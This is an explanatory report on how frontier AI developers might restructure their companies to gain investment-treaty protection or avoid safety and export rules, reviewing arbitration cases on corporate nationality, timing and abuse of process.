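# Jurisdictional structuring by frontier AI developers: treaty protection and the reach of safety rules

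## What is jurisdictional structuring, and why might an AI developer use it?

Jurisdictional structuring means choosing where a business group's companies and assets are legally located in order to change which laws and treaties apply to them. Multinational firms have done this for decades, largely to pay less tax. Some have also done it to gain the right to claim compensation from a government under an investment treaty, in which states promise certain standards of treatment to each other's investors. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can use the same techniques, and they now face binding rules in several places. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists, among others, a Californian frontier-safety law in force since January 2026 and European Union duties on the most powerful models,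 with enforcement powers dating from August.

A developer might restructure with either of two aims. One is to gain rights against a state where it continues to operate. For example, a hypothetical Delaware corporation called Halden wants to build a data centre in a country that has an investment treaty with the Netherlands but not with the United States. Halden forms a Dutch company to own the local firm that builds and runs the site. Five years later, the host country bans training runs above a certain size, and the site loses most of its value. Halden still has to obey the ban, but its Dutch company can bring a claim for compensation under the treaty, which Halden could not have done itself.

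The other aim is to put an activity beyond a state's rules. Suppose the United States requires a licence for every training run on its territory above a compute threshold, a set number of computing operations. Halden sets up a subsidiary abroad, rents computing capacity there, trains its next model on it, and sells access over the internet to the same American customers as before. This gives Halden no right to sue anyone. Halden is betting that the rule, as Congress wrote it, does not cover the foreign run. If Congress had instead required a licence to offer a model to users in the United States, Halden would still need one, because its customers are still there.

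The two aims conflict. A treaty normally protects investments in the host state's territory, so a company with buildings, staff and permits there has a stronger claim, but it also has more to lose if it breaks the host state's law. A developer that serves a country entirely from servers elsewhere is harder to inspect or fine. However, Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi (2026), in *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration*, warn that such a company risks looking like a trader rather than an investor, in which case it has no treaty claim.

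### Companies and their nationality

Both techniques work because ordinary company law treats each company in a group as a separate legal person. A holding company's main business is owning shares in other companies. A subsidiary is a company that another company controls, normally by owning most of its shares. Each company has its own nationality, so a group known as "an American AI lab" may include companies of other nationalities. Most treaties define a company's nationality by the country where it is incorporated, and some add a further condition, such as having a head office or real business there.

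Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which a company files with US regulators before it first sells shares to the public, lists Delaware as the state of incorporation and San Francisco as the head office. The parent company is American on either test. A subsidiary it formed in Dublin would be Irish, even if every decision about it came from San Francisco.

Halden's Dutch company exploits this. Lawyers call the arrangement treaty structuring, which means placing ownership in a company from a chosen state so that a treaty covers the investment. The chosen state becomes the home state, whose nationality the investor holds, and the state where the data centre stands is the host state. Tribunals have accepted many such arrangements but rejected others as an abuse of process, mainly when the investor restructured after the dispute was already foreseeable.

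### What an investment treaty gives an investor

UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, publishes the standard count of investment treaties. Its *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) lists at least 2,661 in force at the end of 2025, out of 3,369 that states have signed. Of the signed treaties, 2,865 are bilateral investment treaties (BITs), and the rest are broader economic agreements with provisions on investment. These figures are minimums because UNCTAD's database depends mainly on information that governments volunteer, according to its *International investment agreements database update* (2026).

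Some of these treaties do not let a company sue a state. Of those signed since 2021, 42 per cent provide only for disputes between the states themselves. But UNCTAD finds that 85 per cent of the treaties in force date from 2010 or earlier, and nearly all treaties of that age protect investors, usually in broad terms. An investor choosing a home state is therefore choosing largely among these older treaties.

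The promises are short and general. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists the usual ones:

- The host state will not expropriate without compensation. This includes indirect expropriation, where a measure leaves title untouched but destroys most of the investment's value.
- It will give fair and equitable treatment, which tribunals often read as barring arbitrary conduct and breaches of specific assurances.
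- It will treat the investor no worse than local investors, or than investors from third countries.
- It will protect the investment from harm ("full protection and security") and let the investor move its money in and out.

Lightfoot and colleagues report that almost 95 per cent of investment treaties include fair and equitable treatment, and they expect it to be central in technology disputes. None of these promises prevents a country from changing its laws, and Lightfoot and colleagues note that tribunals have accepted that no investor can reasonably expect the law to stay as it was when it invested.

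Unlike most international agreements, investment treaties let foreign investors enforce them directly. Through investor-state arbitration (ISDS), an investor can claim compensation from the host state before an arbitral tribunal without its home government taking up the case. The claimant must hold the nationality of the other treaty state and own or control a qualifying investment. Treaties tend to define investment broadly, and shares, loans, permits and intellectual property commonly qualify. Germany's 2008 model treaty refers to "every kind of asset". Quinn Emanuel stresses that lawyers have to check coverage for each company in the ownership chain, because protection for one owner does not automatically extend to everyone with money in the project.

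The tribunal is a panel of arbitrators whom the disputing parties appoint for that one case. Many cases follow the rules of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Others use the arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, a United Nations commission that drafts rules but does not decide cases, or go to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce or the International Chamber of Commerce. Awards are binding. Courts in ICSID member states must enforce an ICSID award much as they would a local judgment. The holder of any other award generally has to ask a court to recognise it first, under the New York Convention.

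An investor that wins usually gets money. Tribunals do not usually order a state to reissue a permit or repeal a law, so if Halden won, the training ban would stay in force and still bind Halden. For a government with a small budget, however, having to pay compensation may be little different from having to repeal the rule. Lightfoot and colleagues report that some governments already worry that investment treaties may limit their power to regulate data flows and privacy.

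UNCTAD knows of 1,463 cases that investors had brought under treaties by the end of 2025, 56 of them new that year. Of the concluded cases, states won 38 per cent and investors won money in 29 per cent. The parties settled another 17 per cent, mostly on confidential terms, so outsiders can't tell how much those claims were worth. Technology companies have brought relatively few cases, and Lightfoot and colleagues find that most of these did not concern new regulation. They predict more cases. Two of the three work at the law firm Cooley, which gives them some interest in the prediction, and there is as yet little case law on AI safety rules to test it against.

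### What a developer owns, and how easily it moves

Whether either aim is realistic depends on what the company would have to place or move. Data centres are the hardest to move. Quinn Emanuel contrasts a software business, which can move people and computing work, with a campus that depends on one grid connection, one water system and one set of permits. Before construction, the developer can play governments off against each other, but afterwards the host state has more bargaining power, so the firm recommends that investors settle treaty coverage before they commit their money.

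Many developers, though, rent much of their computing power. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, names Microsoft, Amazon and Google as the main suppliers of data centres and reports that almost all of their AI sites are in the United States. Renting from them binds a developer through its contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic has committed to enormous cloud purchases while its customers are free to leave at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the commitments at roughly $800 billion. A new parent company in another country would not by itself cancel such commitments. The developer also could not easily close for months to relocate, since its customers would go elsewhere.

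Chips are small enough to ship anywhere, but scale and law are obstacles to moving them. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while Redwood Research estimates that a frontier developer would have to move millions. Taking controlled chips out of the United States counts as an export even if the owner doesn't sell them, and the president can change the list of controlled items without congressional approval.

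Model weights, the numbers learned in training, are by contrast very valuable and easy to move. Whoever holds them can run the model, and copying them takes only a storage device or a network connection. The barrier to moving them abroad is again legal. Redwood Research argues that the president could use emergency economic powers to block such a transfer, and that a foreign company would attract suspicion if it suddenly offered a highly capable model it had not trained.

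The US used this power in June 2026, when the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their safeguards on cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first use of US export controls on an AI model, as opposed to chips. The department later reversed its ban on Fable 5. Because the order was based on users' nationality, hosting the models on servers in another country would not have avoided it.

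Staff can leave individually. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading US laboratories at up to 70 per cent, which suggests that many could work elsewhere without great difficulty. A commenter on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* pointed out that companies in allied countries, such as France's Mistral, already hire from American laboratories without objection from Washington. The post's author agreed that staff can probably move, and claimed only that they cannot take the company's intellectual property with them. This is a large concession if know-how matters most, but Redwood Research thinks that what departing staff know is probably too little to compete with the laboratories that stay.

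User-facing services are the easiest to supply from abroad. Lightfoot and colleagues note that Meta has users in virtually every country and offices in 37, and that PayPal operates in 200 countries and regions with a physical presence in 29. But the users and the revenue they bring stay in the same countries, which gives those countries' governments a basis for regulation.

A developer's legal structure is the easiest thing to move. Setting up a new holding company takes some paperwork and a modest fee, and no chips or engineers have to relocate. This may be enough to gain treaty protection, as long as the company holds a real investment. To escape a rule on training, the developer has to move the training itself, which requires chips, power and skilled staff in the new place.

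### Planning, arbitrage and evasion

Little jurisdictional structuring is unlawful in itself. A group may put its holding company in a state for its better tax treatment and also consider that state's investment treaties. Quinn Emanuel advises that a genuine structure set up before a dispute becomes foreseeable may bring treaty protection, even if the treaty influenced the choice of state.

Evasion means breaking a rule that still applies, usually by hiding or misdescribing the facts. Halden would be evading the licence rule if it reported that its foreign subsidiary had trained a model when Halden's own engineers had trained it on machines in Virginia. If the training actually took place abroad, Halden has engaged in regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or rearranging an activity so that a lighter set of rules applies. Arbitrage can be legal even when it defeats the purpose of the rule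 being avoided.

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) compares the practice to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax, and warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to places with looser rules. The essay names no developer that has done so, although Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, did move its headquarters to Singapore. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (2026), by the campaign group ControlAI, similarly warns that American companies could respond to a domestic ban on new data centres by building in the United Arab Emirates or China.

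Any such plan has to work both in law and in practice. For the treaty aim, working in law means that a tribunal would accept the Dutch company as a proper claimant. For the escape aim, it means that the licence rule, as worded, does not cover a training run abroad. Whether the plan works in practice depends on where the chips, contracts and customers are. A plan can work in law and still fail in practice. For example, Halden's foreign subsidiary might fall clearly outside the licence rule but have nothing to train on because the US government had refused to let the chips be exported.

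## How does a change of corporate structure bring treaty protection?

Suppose Halden at first owns the local data-centre firm directly and, as an American company, has no treaty claim. It then sets up its Dutch company and transfers its shares in the local firm to that company. Nothing changes at the data centre, and Halden still controls it, but the local firm now has a Dutch shareholder.

| Link in the chain | Before | After |
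|---|---|---|
| Parent | Halden (Delaware) | Halden (Delaware) |
| Holding company | None | Halden Netherlands (Dutch) |
| Owner of the data centre | Local firm (host country) | Local firm (host country) |
| Treaty available against the host country | None | The Dutch treaty |

The Dutch company can bring a claim only if it qualifies as Dutch under the treaty and its shares qualify as an investment. The company must also have acquired the shares in time, and the host country must have consented to arbitration.

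The United States has no investment treaty with the Philippines, so Chevron sued the Philippines through a Swiss subsidiary, under Switzerland's treaty, as Yilmaz Vastardis (2020) describes in *Corporate Investors' Nationality and Reforming Investment Treaties*. About a third of investor-state claims come from companies whose ultimate parent is in a third country, according to IISD's *World Investment Report 2016, “Investor Nationality”* (2016), a think tank's summary of UNCTAD research, though these claimants did not necessarily restructure to get a treaty. In a sample of some 720,000 foreign affiliates in UNCTAD's *Investor Nationality* (2016), parents held 41 per cent through at least one company in another country. Many of these ownership chains are left over from mergers, joint ventures and expansion, and UNCTAD considers it difficult to separate these causes from tax and legal planning.

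### The company's nationality

Treaties determine a company's nationality by its place of incorporation, its seat (roughly, the head office) or sometimes the nationality of whoever controls it, and some combine these tests. *Recalibrating the International Investment Regime Through Narrowed Jurisdiction* (García Olmedo, 2020) cites a study in which about 40 per cent of treaties used incorporation alone. Britain's treaties usually use only that test, while most French treaties also require the company to have its seat in the home state. The control test mostly widens protection. Dutch treaties, for instance, tend to cover a company from a third country if Dutch nationals control it.

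The best-known decision on incorporation is Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine. The claimant, a Lithuanian publishing and printing company, alleged that the Ukrainian authorities had pursued its Ukrainian subsidiary with tax investigations, lawsuits and seizures of documents because the claimant had published a book favourable to Yulia Tymoshenko, then a leading opposition politician. Ukraine objected that the claim really came from its own citizens, because Ukrainians owned 99 per cent of the company and made up two-thirds of its management.

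Two of the three arbitrators rejected the objection in ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction* of April 2004. The treaty between Ukraine and Lithuania covered "any entity established in the territory" of Lithuania under Lithuanian law, with no further condition. Ukraine's treaty with the United States has a denial of benefits clause, which lets a state refuse protection to foreign-controlled companies with no substantial business in their home state. The majority inferred that Ukraine and Lithuania had left out such a clause on purpose, and held that arbitrators should not add one. The dates support that inference, since Ukraine signed the two treaties within a month of each other in early 1994.

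Ukraine also asked the tribunal to pierce the corporate veil, which means disregarding a company and looking at its owners. The majority accepted that international law allows this in cases such as fraud or the evasion of legal obligations, but found that Ukraine had shown no such conduct. The founders also could not have set up Tokios Tokelės to exploit the treaty, because the treaty came into force six years later.

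Unlike Tokios Tokelės, which had done real business in Lithuania, the claimant in Saluka v. Czech Republic had little business of its own in its home state. The Japanese financial group Nomura bought a large stake in the Czech bank IPB in 1998 through a British subsidiary, which then passed the shares to Saluka, a Dutch company it wholly controlled. The Czech government argued that a shell with no real connection to the Netherlands should not be able to use the Dutch treaty. The tribunal had some sympathy for this argument, but the treaty required only that a company be constituted under Dutch law, and the arbitrators refused to substitute a stricter definition. Brawn (2006), in *Saluka Investments BV v Czech Republic*, reports that they found a breach of the treaty's Article 3, which promises fair and equitable treatment, but not of Article 5, on expropriation.

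Under a control test, a company can count as a national of a country where it is not incorporated. In Mobil v. Venezuela, the oil company had placed a Dutch holding company above two Delaware companies, each of which owned a company in the Bahamas. The arbitrators held, in ICSID's *Decision on Jurisdiction* (2010), that all four of the lower companies were Dutch nationals under the treaty. Venezuela objected that the holding company did not really run them, but the arbitrators saw no need to investigate. The treaty's protocol accepted as proof of control a shareholding large enough to make control possible, and the Dutch company held 100 per cent.

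### Shares held through other companies

Halden's Dutch company owns the local firm directly, but Mobil's was three steps away from its Venezuelan oil projects. Bahamian companies at the bottom of the chain held a 41⅔ per cent interest in the Cerro Negro project and 50 per cent of La Ceiba. The ICSID tribunal in Mobil rejected Venezuela's argument that the treaty protected only direct investments, because the treaty covered "every kind of asset", including shares, and had no rule against other companies standing between the investor and the project.

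García Olmedo notes that few treaties specify a minimum shareholding, so a shareholder may be able to claim for the fall in value of its shares when a state measure harms the company. Different companies in the same corporate chain may also bring related claims under different treaties. A host state that thinks it is dealing with one foreign investor may therefore face several claimants.

### Timing

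The ICSID Convention, the agreement that set up the Centre, requires a company to hold the nationality of a member state other than the host state on the date the parties consent to arbitration, but it sets no minimum age for the company. The claimant must also have made its investment before the alleged breach. If the alleged breach is a new law, the claimant must have invested before the state adopted it, as a lawyer's commentary on Philip Morris v. Australia explains (*Timely Structuring of Investments Becomes a Moving Target*, Wolters Kluwer).

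Philip Morris's Hong Kong subsidiary met this deadline by a few months. It bought the group's Australian business in February 2011, and Australia's parliament passed a law requiring plain cigarette packets that November. The subsidiary also argued that it had controlled the business since 2001 by approving spending and supervising staff. The tribunal rejected this argument, according to two Baker McKenzie lawyers in Global Arbitration News, because the subsidiary had been following group policy and needed approval from the American parent. A regional office that only manages a business might therefore not count as having an investment in it. The claim still failed as an abuse of process, because the dispute was foreseeable when the subsidiary bought the shares.

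An investor can also lose treaty protection by restructuring. In the Loewen case, a Canadian company went bankrupt while it was suing the United States and assigned the claim to a new Canadian company owned by an American firm. The arbitrators treated the claimant as having become American and dismissed the case, because they believed its nationality had to stay the same from the events in dispute until the decision. The majority of the ICSID tribunal in Tokios Tokelės thought that the Loewen tribunal had pierced the corporate veil without admitting it. An English appeal from 2025, *The Czech Republic v Diag Human SE & Anor*, concerned a similar risk under a control test. A company with its seat in Liechtenstein had counted as Swiss because a Swiss national controlled it, and the appeals centred on events in 2011 that put his control in question.

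### Consent

Even a company that meets all these conditions can go to arbitration only if the host state has consented to it. States often consent in advance, in the treaty itself, to arbitration with any investor from the other state. The investor then accepts by filing a claim. Venezuela's treaty with the Netherlands contained "unconditional consent" of this kind.

Mobil needed the Dutch company for this reason. The Mobil companies had also relied on a Venezuelan investment law of 1999, but the arbitrators found that Venezuela had not consented to ICSID arbitration in that law. Mobil Corporation, the American parent, had relied only on the law, so it could not continue in the case. The Dutch company and the four companies below it remained.

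A state consents to arbitrate only with the investors that the treaty covers. Tokios Tokelės, a Lithuanian company, filed its claim together with its Ukrainian subsidiary. ICSID's staff pointed out that Ukraine and Lithuania had not agreed to treat a Ukrainian company as Lithuanian, and Tokios Tokelės continued alone.

### What Mobil gained, and what it did not

Mobil put about $1.9 billion into Cerro Negro, the larger project, between 1999 and 2002, with no Dutch company involved. The events that led to the claim came later:

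| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2004 | Venezuela raises the royalty on the project from 1 to 16⅔ per cent |
| February–June 2005 | Mobil complains in writing about royalties, and then about a bill to raise income tax from 34 to 50 per cent |
| 27 October 2005 | Mobil forms the Dutch company |
| 21 February 2006 | The Dutch company acquires the Cerro Negro chain |
| 23 November 2006 | The Dutch company acquires the La Ceiba chain |
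| January–June 2007 | Venezuela announces the nationalisation of both projects and takes them |

Venezuela called the restructuring an abuse of right, also known as abuse of process. The arbitrators found that its main purpose, and perhaps its only one, was access to ICSID arbitration, but they held unanimously that this was "a perfectly legitimate goal" for future disputes. They reasoned that the dispute over nationalisation could not have arisen before Venezuela acted in 2007, so it was a future dispute when Mobil restructured. They also noted that Mobil had told Venezuela about the new owner and that Venezuela had not objected at the time.

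But Mobil had complained about royalties and income tax before the Dutch company existed. The arbitrators held that restructuring only to bring an existing dispute before a tribunal would be an abusive manipulation of the treaty system, so they accepted only disputes that arose after the Dutch company had acquired the relevant shares.

Mobil lost part of its claim for this reason. The tribunal awarded $1.6 billion in 2014 but excluded the income tax claim, according to McNair Chambers' *ICSID Tribunal Awards US1.6 Billion Against Venezuela*. Venezuela did not raise the tax rate until August 2006, six months after the Dutch company took over Cerro Negro, but Mobil had been complaining about the bill since 2005. The tribunal did accept a claim over an extraction tax that Venezuela introduced in May 2006. An ICSID committee later annulled nearly 90 per cent of the award on a ground unrelated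 to the Dutch company. The tribunal had wrongly ignored contract terms when it calculated compensation, according to Leach's *ICSID Committee Annuls Nearly 90% of Award Against Venezuela*.

Mobil restructured when its relations with the government were already bad, and a cautious executive in 2005 might well have worried about nationalisation. The Mobil arbitrators asked whether the dispute already existed, but later tribunals have asked whether it was foreseeable, which is a harder test for an investor in Mobil's position to pass.

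### The argument over treaty shopping

Critics call this practice treaty shopping or nationality planning. Prosper Weil, the president of the Tokios Tokelės tribunal, made one of the best-known attacks on it in ICSID's *Dissenting Opinion* (2004). He agreed with his two colleagues that Tokios Tokelės had done nothing improper, but he thought the tribunal should have started from the ICSID Convention. The Convention sets the outer limits of a tribunal's power, and two states can narrow those limits in their own treaty but cannot widen them. Its purpose is to encourage investment across borders. In Weil's view, this was an investment by Ukrainians, with Ukrainian capital, in Ukraine, and it belonged in Ukrainian courts.

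Weil also relied on an exception in the Convention. Host states often require foreigners to invest through a local company, and the Convention lets the parties agree to treat such a company as foreign because foreigners control it. He reasoned that if foreign control can bring a locally incorporated company under the Convention, local control should keep out a company incorporated abroad. The majority replied that the drafters meant the exception to widen access to arbitration and that it applies only by agreement, which Ukraine and Lithuania had not made.

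The majority has the stronger textual argument, but its reading leads to an odd result. The Convention bars individuals who hold the host state's nationality from suing that state, even if they also hold another nationality. Yet a group of such individuals can apparently sue if they own a foreign company. Large sums can depend on this. Triefus noted in an interview for the ILA Reporter that the ultimate beneficiaries of the largest investment award in history, Yukos v. Russia, were Russian nationals.

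Weil's argument would not stop Halden, however, because Halden's money is American and crosses a border to reach the host country. Weil also said that tribunals should not look behind the corporate structure in every case. The objection to Halden's Dutch company is that it undermines reciprocity. The host country promised to protect Dutch investors, and in return the Netherlands promised to protect the host country's investors. If Halden can use the Dutch treaty, an American company gets the benefit of the host country's promise, while the host country's investors get nothing from the United States. UNCTAD similarly warns that bilateral treaties lose their focus once investors of many nationalities can use them.

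One defense of the practice is that the host country wanted foreign investment and got it. The argument is strongest when the investor set up its corporate structure before committing its money, because the treaty may then have influenced the decision to invest. It is weaker for Cerro Negro, where Mobil had spent most of its money before the Dutch company existed. La Ceiba fits the argument better, since Mobil and its partner committed roughly $1.3 billion to that project in December 2005, after Mobil had formed the Dutch company.

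Defenders also argue that a state that dislikes shell companies can write a narrower treaty, by requiring a real head office in the home state or insisting on a denial of benefits clause. García Olmedo doubts that states usually omit such limits by choice. He cites Louis Wells, who argued that states agreed to much broader definitions than better-informed negotiators would have wanted, and reports that only 215 of 2,577 treaties in an UNCTAD database have a denial of benefits clause. Ukraine is a poor example of an uninformed state, given the treaty it signed with the United States in the same season. Wells's account is plausible for many other governments, and they can't correct the mistake alone, because an amendment needs the other state's agreement.

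The Tokios Tokelės majority also valued predictability. Anyone can check where a company is incorporated, whereas control can be hard to establish. UNCTAD gives the example of a company that holds only 40 per cent of another but fully controls it through cross-shareholdings. Wolters Kluwer's *Treaty Shopping by Dual Nationals Through the Use of Interposed Corporate Entities* points out that, even under a control test, it is unclear whether arbitrators have to trace a corporate chain up to its ultimate controller. But this predictability mostly helps the investor. The host state can easily verify that Halden's company is Dutch once the company has appeared, but when the state signed the treaty, it could not have known that it was also making promises to Halden.

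Treaty shopping also weakens reform. Suppose a country renegotiates its treaty with France to protect its power to regulate, but leaves an older, more generous Dutch treaty in force. A French company can then invest through a Dutch holding company and rely on the older terms. García Olmedo concludes that other reforms will achieve little unless states also restrict who can bring claims.

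## When do tribunals reject a restructured claim as an abuse of process?

Even if Halden's Dutch company meets every condition in the treaty, its claim may fail before the tribunal considers whether the training ban was fair. The tribunal lacks jurisdiction if Halden restructures after the host country has adopted the ban, because the country had no treaty obligations to the Dutch company at the time. If Halden restructures while the ban is still a proposal, the tribunal has jurisdiction but may refuse the claim as an abuse of process.

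### Existing disputes and foreseeable ones

The timing objection is called *ratione temporis*, "by reason of time". For a new law, it depends on the date of adoption, even if disagreement over the law began earlier. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015), the arbitrators in Philip Morris v. Australia followed Gremcitel v. Peru, where the tribunal reasoned that a Peruvian authority could have dropped its resolution at any point before adopting it, leaving the claimants with nothing to sue over.

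Abuse of process concerns restructuring in the months or years before that date, when the state has not yet acted but the investor can foresee a dispute. Polonskaya and Hajjar (2025), in *What is the Role of the Abuse of Process Doctrine*, trace the doctrine to the wider principle of abuse of rights, which bars people from using a right for a purpose other than the one it exists for. The investor does have a right to sue, but the state objects to how the investor acquired it.

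The two objections can lead to different results when a state's conduct continues for years. A tribunal that considers only timing can hear complaints about everything the state did after the restructuring, whatever the investor knew beforehand. A finding of abuse can bar those complaints too. The *Award* in Cascade v. Turkey (ICSID, 2021) explains the difference, drawing on Pac Rim v. El Salvador, an earlier mining case.

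Tribunals still disagree about whether abuse removes their jurisdiction or makes a claim inadmissible, meaning that they have the power to hear it but decline to. The Philip Morris tribunal declared the claims inadmissible, while the Cascade tribunal dismissed the claims before it for lack of jurisdiction, after remarking that both approaches lead to the same outcome. When the Philip Morris tribunal divided the costs, the company tried to benefit from the distinction by arguing that it had won on jurisdiction. The tribunal answered that this did not make the abuse any less significant.

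### Who has to prove abuse

The investor has to prove that it meets the treaty's conditions, but the state has to prove the facts behind an abuse objection. This is difficult for the state because the investor holds the records that would show why it restructured. Australia therefore argued that the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, was enough. Philip Morris wanted the tribunal to presume its good faith and to require compelling evidence of bad faith close to fraud.

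The arbitrators called the threshold for abuse high, as earlier tribunals had, but they held that a state does not have to prove bad faith. The objective test is whether an investor without treaty protection restructured to obtain it in view of a specific, foreseeable dispute.

The usual explanation for the high threshold comes from Chevron v. Ecuador (2008). The tribunal reasoned that anyone who holds a right can normally enforce it, so exceptions should be very rare, and that bad faith is a serious charge that calls for strong evidence. The second reason is much weaker if states can succeed without proving bad faith. Cascade offers a better explanation: most transactions have a genuine commercial purpose, so the evidence will only rarely point to a sham. On this view, the high threshold applies to proof that the transaction was abusive, and the state does not also have to show that its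 own harmful measure was already highly probable.

### How the test developed

Phoenix Action, an Israeli company, bought two Czech companies in 2002 and later sued the Czech Republic under the Israeli-Czech treaty. The companies were already in legal trouble, and the authorities had frozen their bank accounts eighteen months before the purchase. The Czech government argued that a Czech national had created Phoenix as a sham to gain access to ICSID (Wolters Kluwer, *Is an investment treaty tribunal entitled to dismiss a claim*). The tribunal agreed that the purchase was a pretext. In April 2009 it rejected the claim and ordered Phoenix to pay all the costs, including the Czech government's legal fees (Vis-Dunbar, 2009, *Tribunal disqualifies "abusive" claim by Phoenix Action against the Czech Republic*).

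The Phoenix arbitrators judged good faith by asking whether the investor intended to do business in the country and made genuine efforts to do so. Later tribunals faced investors with real businesses, so they paid more attention to what the investor could have foreseen.

| Case and decision | Restructuring | Dispute | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Action v. Czech Republic, April 2009 | 2002: Israeli company buys two Czech companies | About 18 months earlier, when the authorities froze the companies' accounts | Claim refused | The purchase had no purpose except access to the treaty |
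| Tidewater v. Venezuela, February 2013 | Early 2009: American shipping group adds a Barbados company | May 2009: Venezuela nationalises the business | Treaty claim goes ahead | Nationalisation was not reasonably foreseeable when the group restructured |
| Lao Holdings v. Laos, February 2014 | January 2012: Aruban company acquires a casino business | Later in 2012, over a tax on casinos | Claim goes ahead | No dispute existed or was highly probable in January |
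| Gremcitel v. Peru, January 2015 | 9 October 2007: French citizen acquires shares in a Peruvian company | 18 October 2007: Peru publishes a resolution affecting its land | Claim refused | The dispute was foreseeable, and the transfer was meant to bring it under a treaty |
| Transglobal v. Panama, June 2016 | American company enters a hydroelectric project after the dispute had begun | From 2006, when Panama cancelled a local businessman's concession | Claim refused | The foreign owner turned a domestic dispute into an international one |

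Phoenix and Transglobal were easier cases than Gremcitel, because the state had already acted before the foreign owner arrived. In Gremcitel, Renée Rose Levy acquired her shares nine days before Peru published the resolution, so her claim survived the timing objection, according to *War grounds and winning streaks*, a case review by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The tribunal rejected the claim as an abuse of process. Without that doctrine, Peru would have had to defend the resolution on its merits. Peru also recovered costs, according to IISD's *Tribunal finds an abuse of process in claimants’ corporate restructuring* (2015).

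The length of time between a restructuring and a dispute does not decide whether a claim is an abuse of process. In *Tidewater Inc v Venezuela* (2013), Tidewater had restructured only a few months before Venezuela took its business, yet it kept its treaty claim. The ICSID tribunal accepted that companies may protect themselves against a general risk of future disputes. It treated the abuse objection as a question of fact about when this particular dispute arose or when the investor could reasonably have foreseen it.

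Tribunals have worded the test inconsistently. The Lao Holdings tribunal wrote in one passage that it is abusive to change a company's nationality when the investor knows of harmful events that may lead to arbitration. In another, it referred to relations deteriorating until a dispute is "highly probable", which is a higher threshold for finding abuse. The Gremcitel tribunal required only that the dispute be foreseeable, and added that restructuring at that point may or may not be abusive depending on the circumstances.

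Arbitrators are not bound by earlier awards, but they cite them heavily, and the same few arbitrators decided many of the leading cases. Brigitte Stern sat on the tribunals in Phoenix, Pac Rim, Tidewater and Lao Holdings, and Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler sat on those in Gremcitel and Philip Morris. So although the awards agree on much, they are less independent of each other than their number suggests.

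### Philip Morris Asia v. Australia

The best-known abuse case is also the closest to a dispute over safety regulation. Australia planned to strip brands, logos and trademarks from cigarette packets to discourage smoking. Until 2011, a Swiss company in the Philip Morris group owned the Australian business, and Switzerland had no investment treaty with Australia, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris Asia Limited -and- The Commonwealth of Australia*. Hong Kong had signed one in 1993, and the group's regional headquarters, Philip Morris Asia, was a Hong Kong company.

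The arbitrators compared what the government did with what the company did over the same period:

| Date | Government | Philip Morris |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A health task force recommends plain packaging | Begins objecting; goes on to call the plan "tantamount to expropriation" and threaten legal action |
| 29 April 2010 | Prime Minister Kevin Rudd and his health minister announce that they will legislate | |
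| 24 June 2010 | Julia Gillard replaces Rudd | |
| July 2010 | Publishes a timetable for having the law ready by mid-2011 | Takes legal advice on a treaty claim |
| August 2010 | An election leads to a minority government under Gillard | |
| 3 September 2010 | | Decides to restructure |
| 11 February 2011 | The Treasury raises no objection to the transfer | |
| 23 February 2011 | | The Hong Kong company acquires the Australian business |
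| 27 June 2011 | | Gives notice of a claim |
| 21 November 2011 | Parliament passes the law | Starts the arbitration the same day |

Philip Morris Asia argued that Australia's plain packaging law expropriated its intellectual property. It wanted Australia to withdraw the law or exempt its investments, or else pay at least $4.16 billion (Williams, *Philip Morris v Australia award released*). The tribunal agreed to Australia's request to consider most of its preliminary objections first, and never decided whether plain packaging breached the treaty.

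The claim passed the timing objection because the Hong Kong company had owned the business for nine months when parliament passed the law. On abuse, Philip Morris argued that nobody could have been confident in September 2010 that the law would pass. Rudd had lost office eight weeks after announcing the plan, and Gillard had signalled that she might revise his policies. The opposition's health spokesman opposed the plan, and Gillard's government had no majority. Mr Pellegrini, the executive who testified about the restructuring, said he began to expect the law to pass only when the opposition backed it in May 2011.

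The tribunal decided that the dispute had been foreseeable since 29 April 2010. No government had withdrawn the plan, so the only doubt was whether the government would keep enough votes to carry it out. The arbitrators noted that every minority government faces this doubt. If it counted against foreseeability, investors could restructure to bring claims against minority governments at a stage when they couldn't do so against majority ones. The nineteen months between the announcement and the law did not help Philip Morris either, since consultation takes time in a democracy and doesn't make the result harder to predict.

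#### The business reasons

The tribunal then considered whether Philip Morris had restructured for other reasons. It accepted that a claim would not normally be abusive if the investor could justify the restructuring independently of the possibility of suing. The company gave four such reasons:

- The transfer belonged to a reorganisation of the whole group, under way since 2005, that was meant to simplify its structure.
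- It matched ownership with management, because the Hong Kong office already supervised the Australian business.
- It reduced tax, through an advantage in how the group repaid its internal debts.
- It gave the regional headquarters a steady cash flow from Australian dividends, which could pay for daily operations or acquisitions.

The company admitted it had also wanted "an additional layer of protection" under the treaty, but said it had not decided to sue until June 2011.

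These explanations are plausible for a multinational company, but Philip Morris failed to prove them. It did not call the decision-makers as witnesses or produce internal papers from the time that adequately set out the business case. The arbitrators gave Pellegrini's evidence limited weight because he did not know the details of the group's legal or corporate strategy. Australia's expert, Professor Lys, found no reason to believe that the restructuring had a business purpose, and Philip Morris neither called him for cross-examination nor presented its own expert in reply. Australia also pointed out that the Hong Kong company had passed all its Australian dividends to a Dutch holding company, which would make the cash-flow argument hard to sustain.

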